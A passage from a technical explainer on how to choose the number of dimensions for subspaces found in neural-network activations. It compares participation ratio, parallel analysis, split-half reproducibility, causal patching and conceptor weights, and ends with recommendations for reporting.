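$$\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2} = \frac{400}{124} \approx 3.2, \qquad \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big) = e^{1.50} \approx 4.5,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the variance along component i. Both equal k when k directions have equal variance and the rest have none. The effective rank gives more weight to weak directions, which is why it triples in the second column. Neither is a count of directions to keep, and rounding 3.2 to 3 does not make it one.

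Both also change with noise and sample size. Adding independent noise of variance 1 to every direction raises the participation ratio of the seven-number spectrum from 3.2 to 4.3. Small samples lower the ratio. For example, 100 samples from a distribution with equal variance in 1,000 dimensions have a participation ratio of about 91, rather than 1,000. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) corrects for both biases by splitting the data in half and using the covariance between the halves, where independent noise averages out. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive a corrected estimator and report that it stays stable as the sample size changes, including on activations from a language model.

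### Separating signal from noise

A noise floor of 1 is correct for the example only if we know the noise has variance 1 and have unlimited data. In a finite sample of n points in d dimensions, the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance of pure noise with variance 1 is near $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$ for large matrices. With as many samples as dimensions, this is 4, and a floor of 4 would leave only the first component of the example.

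Kaiser's rule does not account for this problem. It keeps every eigenvalue above 1 after each coordinate has been rescaled to variance 1. Jha (2026), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals*, explains that this shortcoming led the psychologist John Horn to propose parallel analysis in 1965. In the usual modern version, researchers repeatedly shuffle each coordinate separately across the inputs, which breaks the correlations between coordinates, and compute a new spectrum each time. They then keep the leading components whose variances exceed, say, the 95th percentile of their shuffled counterparts. The two rules can disagree even on small problems. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analysed AI models' scores on six benchmarks and found a second eigenvalue of 1.49. Kaiser's rule would keep it, but parallel analysis rejected it because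 the shuffled cutoff was 1.92.

Parallel analysis has a serious weakness for neural networks because shuffling makes its results depend on the choice of coordinates. If the seven coordinates of the example are the principal components, they are already uncorrelated, and shuffling cannot push the largest variance below 10, so parallel analysis keeps no components. Rotating the activations can give every coordinate the same variance, 20/7 or about 2.9, without changing the spectrum. With plenty of samples, the shuffled variances are then all close to 2.9, and parallel analysis keeps two components.

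*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) tested this in five language models by rotating their activations and adjusting the weights to keep the output the same. The test used a score for whether a retrieved text contains the evidence needed to answer a question. In the median comparison, the rotation changed the number of components for 79 percent of texts. The changes were usually small, with a median of 2 from a typical count of 39, but they altered 26 percent of the yes-or-no decisions. Repeating the shuffles with a new random seed but no rotation altered none of 1,200 decisions. Karasan also proves that, when all rotations are allowed, no reference built only from the activations can at once preserve the distribution of every coordinate, rotate with the data and remove the correlations.

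A strong component can also make a weaker one fail the test, an error statisticians call shadowing. If the largest variance in the rotated example rises from 10 to 24, the average rises to 4.9, and the component with variance 4 no longer passes even though it hasn't changed. Jha argues that extreme values can inflate the shuffled spectrum in the same way, and proposes replacing each coordinate's values with their ranks before shuffling.

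### False positives

Chandak and Yun use reproducibility instead. They split the data into random halves, take the leading D components of one half as a reference, and measure how much of each component from the other half lies inside it. If $q_j$ is the share of the squared length of component j that does, one version of their rule chooses the k that maximises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}(q_j - t).$$

In 1,000 dimensions with D = 20, a random direction has an average share of 2 percent, and they set t at about 4 percent. The table compares their two versions with three existing methods on simulated data with 1,000 samples and 1,000 dimensions. A false positive means finding any component in pure noise. For the second column, each number in the data had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being multiplied by 30. For the last column, the data contained four weak signals, with variances of 3.2 to 3.6, in Gaussian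 noise of variance 1.

| Method | False positives, Gaussian noise (%) | False positives, rare huge values (%) | Exactly four signals found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split halves, squared cosines | 0.6 | 14.1 | 74.4 |
| Split halves, cosines | 0.6 | 8.2 | 91.2 |
| Bulk eigenvalue matching | 0.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Gavish–Donoho threshold | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Deflated parallel analysis | 10.4 | 6.3 | 82.6 |

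Bulk eigenvalue matching, which fits the noise part of the spectrum, was the best method for data without extreme values, but it found about 18 components in pure noise when a few values were extreme. Splitting the data limits such errors because an extreme value appears in only one half. At this sample size, a signal needs a variance above 2 to be detectable in the full data, but above 2.4 in the halves because each has fewer samples.

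The Gavish–Donoho threshold missed all the weak signals in most runs because it is designed to keep only components that improve the reconstruction of the data, which here requires a variance of about 4. A signal with a variance of 3 is detectable, but including its noisy estimate would make the reconstruction worse.

Sample size can matter more than the choice of rule. *Asymptotics for Model Selection in Probabilistic Principal Component Analysis* (2026) tested the Bayesian information criterion, which trades fit against the number of parameters, on 20-dimensional data. With 250 samples, the criterion gave the correct number when there were 10 components but selected none when there were 19. With 4,000 samples, it was correct in both cases. For researchers who need a stated error rate, *Principal component analysis in econometrics* (Matsumura and Tachibana, 2025) proposes adding components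 one at a time, using a test whose false-positive rate is exact in large samples.

### Variance and causal importance

Counting the signals in the activations, even perfectly, does not measure how many directions a network uses. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that, after the third block of GPT-2, 2 of 768 dimensions hold 90 percent of the variance, so a 90 percent threshold would give k = 2. But keeping only eight dimensions, with about 95 percent of the variance, raised the model's perplexity to 3,441. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, and is typically in the tens for a working GPT-2. The paper's explanation is that a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it, and principal components measure only variance.

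In a controlled experiment, *Representation biases* (2025) trained a small network to classify two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. The last layer read both in the same way, but the easy property accounted for more than 50 percent of the variance in the preceding layer and the hard one for about 5 percent. A variance threshold of 50 percent would discard the hard property, even though classifying it is half of the network's task. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore recommends measuring explained variance and behavioural effect separately.

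These rules also count directions for everything else that varies in the data, such as topic and sentence length. To count only the directions related to a concept, researchers can apply the rules to the differences between class means or to the covariance between activations and labels. This removes variation unrelated to the labels, but it does not show that the network uses the remaining directions.

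### Rules based on a task

Cross-validated prediction chooses the k that predicts best on data not used to find the subspace. *Dynamic factor and double PCA models for partially observed survival curves* (2026) used it to forecast demand for short-term rentals, and tested whether each extra component systematically changed the forecast error. The same test would suit probes, because their scores often differ less between neighbouring ranks than between test folds. Cross-validation estimates the best k for a particular predictor and amount of data. With few labels, it favours a small k even if the concept has many dimensions, as the GPT-2 correctness sweep suggested.

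INLP and the iterative erasure count remove directions until a probe fails. As the comparisons with R-LACE and mean projection showed, this rule gives only an upper limit on the guarding rank, and only if newly trained probes perform at chance on new data.

The last rule is to choose the rank beyond which an intervention's effect stops growing, though sometimes the effect never levels off. This rule measures behaviour directly, but the rank it gives depends on the intervention and the output measure. When the output measure compares two fixed answers, the effect can level off at k = 1 regardless of the concept's dimension, as in the interchange experiments of Tanyel and Ayvaz.

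### The 1,180-dimensional subspace

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose a rank with a permutation test and then checked it with a sweep. They gave models up to 48 example pairs of descriptions and words, such as "dried grape" and "raisin", followed by a new description to name. The descriptions came from a database of 1,854 everyday objects.

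In Llama-3.1 70B, whose activations have 8,192 dimensions, they looked for directions along which layers 38 to 79 represent the objects in the same way. They then shuffled the objects separately at each layer, 500 times, and counted the directions on which the layers agreed more than they did in 95 percent of the shuffles. The median count over five runs was 1,180. The test shuffles whole activations instead of single coordinates, so rotating a layer's activations does not change the result. It estimates how many directions the layers share, which may differ from how many the model uses to answer.

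With 1,180 dimensions and 24 examples, swapping the subspace from a correct prompt into one with the wrong description to name restored up to 98 percent of the lost performance. Random subspaces of the same rank did much worse. Xu and colleagues then repeated the experiments with 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions, and the measures favoured different ranks:

- Patching restored more performance as the rank grew, and 2,048 dimensions restored more than 1,180.
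- Ablation also did more damage at higher ranks, while ablating random subspaces had little effect even at 2,048.
- Keeping only the subspace and discarding the rest preserved nearly all performance in most layers at about 1,180 dimensions, and going to 2,048 changed little.
- The relations between objects stayed almost identical across layers at every rank up to 1,180, but matched much less well at 2,048. Agreement between different sets of examples also fell.

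The paper calls 1,180 dimensions a reasonable operating point, which is fair for someone who wants a subspace that is both shared across layers and nearly sufficient. But the effects of patching and ablation had not levelled off at that rank, so it does not mark where the causal effect ends. The alignment test does not single out 1,180 either, because 64 dimensions also passed.

The number of objects may explain part of the drop at rank 2,048. If each object supplied one activation, the centred activations would span at most 1,853 dimensions, so at least 195 of the 2,048 directions would be arbitrary. The number of objects may also have influenced the chosen rank, which was between 1,180 and 1,292 in five models with 3,584 to 8,192 dimensions. The chosen rank was highest, at 1,537, in the narrowest model.

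The narrowest model, Qwen2.5-3B, has only 2,048 dimensions. Random subspaces often matched or beat the learned one there, and Xu and colleagues infer that smaller models rely on more diffuse representations. But the 1,537-dimensional subspace takes up 75 percent of that model's space, compared with 14 percent for the subspace in the 70-billion-parameter model. A random subspace that large contains most of any activation, so it is much harder to beat. Comparing the models at equal shares of their dimensions would show how much of the difference between them remains.

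The permutation test chose 1,245 dimensions in Llama-3-8B. In the same model, *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* used at most 73, chosen from the covariance between activations and correct outputs for 34 relations, such as a country and its capital. Swapping these 73 dimensions from a correct prompt into a corrupted one raised accuracy from 40.0 to 60.5 percent, while swapping the whole activation raised it to 65.5. Swapping only the other 4,023 dimensions left it at 40.0, so they helped only when swapped together with the 73. The two ranks are compatible because the 73 dimensions are meant to distinguish relations, while the 1,245 are meant to capture everything that many layers share about hundreds of objects.

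### Soft cut-offs

Researchers can avoid a hard cut-off by weighting directions as conceptors do. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) explains that these weights balance an accurate copy of the activations against a penalty on large weights. For a direction with variance λ, the weight c minimises

$$\lambda(1-c)^2 + \varepsilon c^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad c = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\varepsilon},$$

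where ε is the inverse square of the aperture. For the seven-number spectrum with ε = 1, the weights are 0.91, 0.80, 0.67 and four of 0.50, and they add up to 4.4.

Soft weights avoid the arbitrary choice between tied directions and keep a small change in the data from adding or removing a whole dimension. Karasan found that a score with weights of this form stayed the same under rotation and identified texts with the evidence about as well as parallel analysis did. But someone still has to choose ε. The formula also treats all variance as signal, so with ε = 1 it gives half weight to four directions that may be pure noise. If the noise is known to have variance 1, a better weight is the signal's share of the variance, (λ − 1)/λ. The weights are then 0.90, 0.75, 0.50 and four zeros, which sum to 2.15.

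Soft weights suit steering and swapping better than erasure. Soft removal multiplies the component along each direction by 1 − c, which is never exactly zero when ε is positive. A linear probe can undo this shrinking with larger coefficients, so in principle the edit removes no information that the probe could use.

### Matching the rule to the claim

The table matches each kind of claim with a way to choose k and the results that should accompany it.

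| Claim | How to choose k | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the concept | Smallest k whose held-out score is close to the best | The full curve, repeated with different numbers of labels, and a test on another dataset |
| An edit erases the concept | Rank of the differences between class means for linear probes; a sweep for nonlinear ones | Newly trained probes of both kinds, the size of the edit, and damage from removing a random subspace of rank k |
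| The network uses what a swap transfers | Smallest k that reproduces the whole-state effect on new pairs | Results at k = d, for the complement and for random subspaces, and the number of possible answers |
| Several directions steer better than one | Best k on validation prompts, with equal tuning for k = 1 | Edit sizes, offsets, and whether the strengths vary with the input |
| Two concepts share directions | The same k for both, at several values | Overlap expected by chance, overlap with unrelated text, and overlap between two estimates of one concept |

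Whatever the claim, the order of the work matters:

1. State the claim and its measure before choosing k, so that a convenient rank cannot decide what counts as success.
2. Use separate data to find the subspace, choose k and test the result.
3. Sweep k on a roughly doubling scale that includes 1 and, for swaps, d. Repeat the matched-rank random control at every k, since its strength grows with k.
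4. Repeat the choice of k on resampled data and, if the rule uses individual coordinates, after a random rotation.
5. Report the range of k over which the conclusion holds, along with the k that the rule chose.
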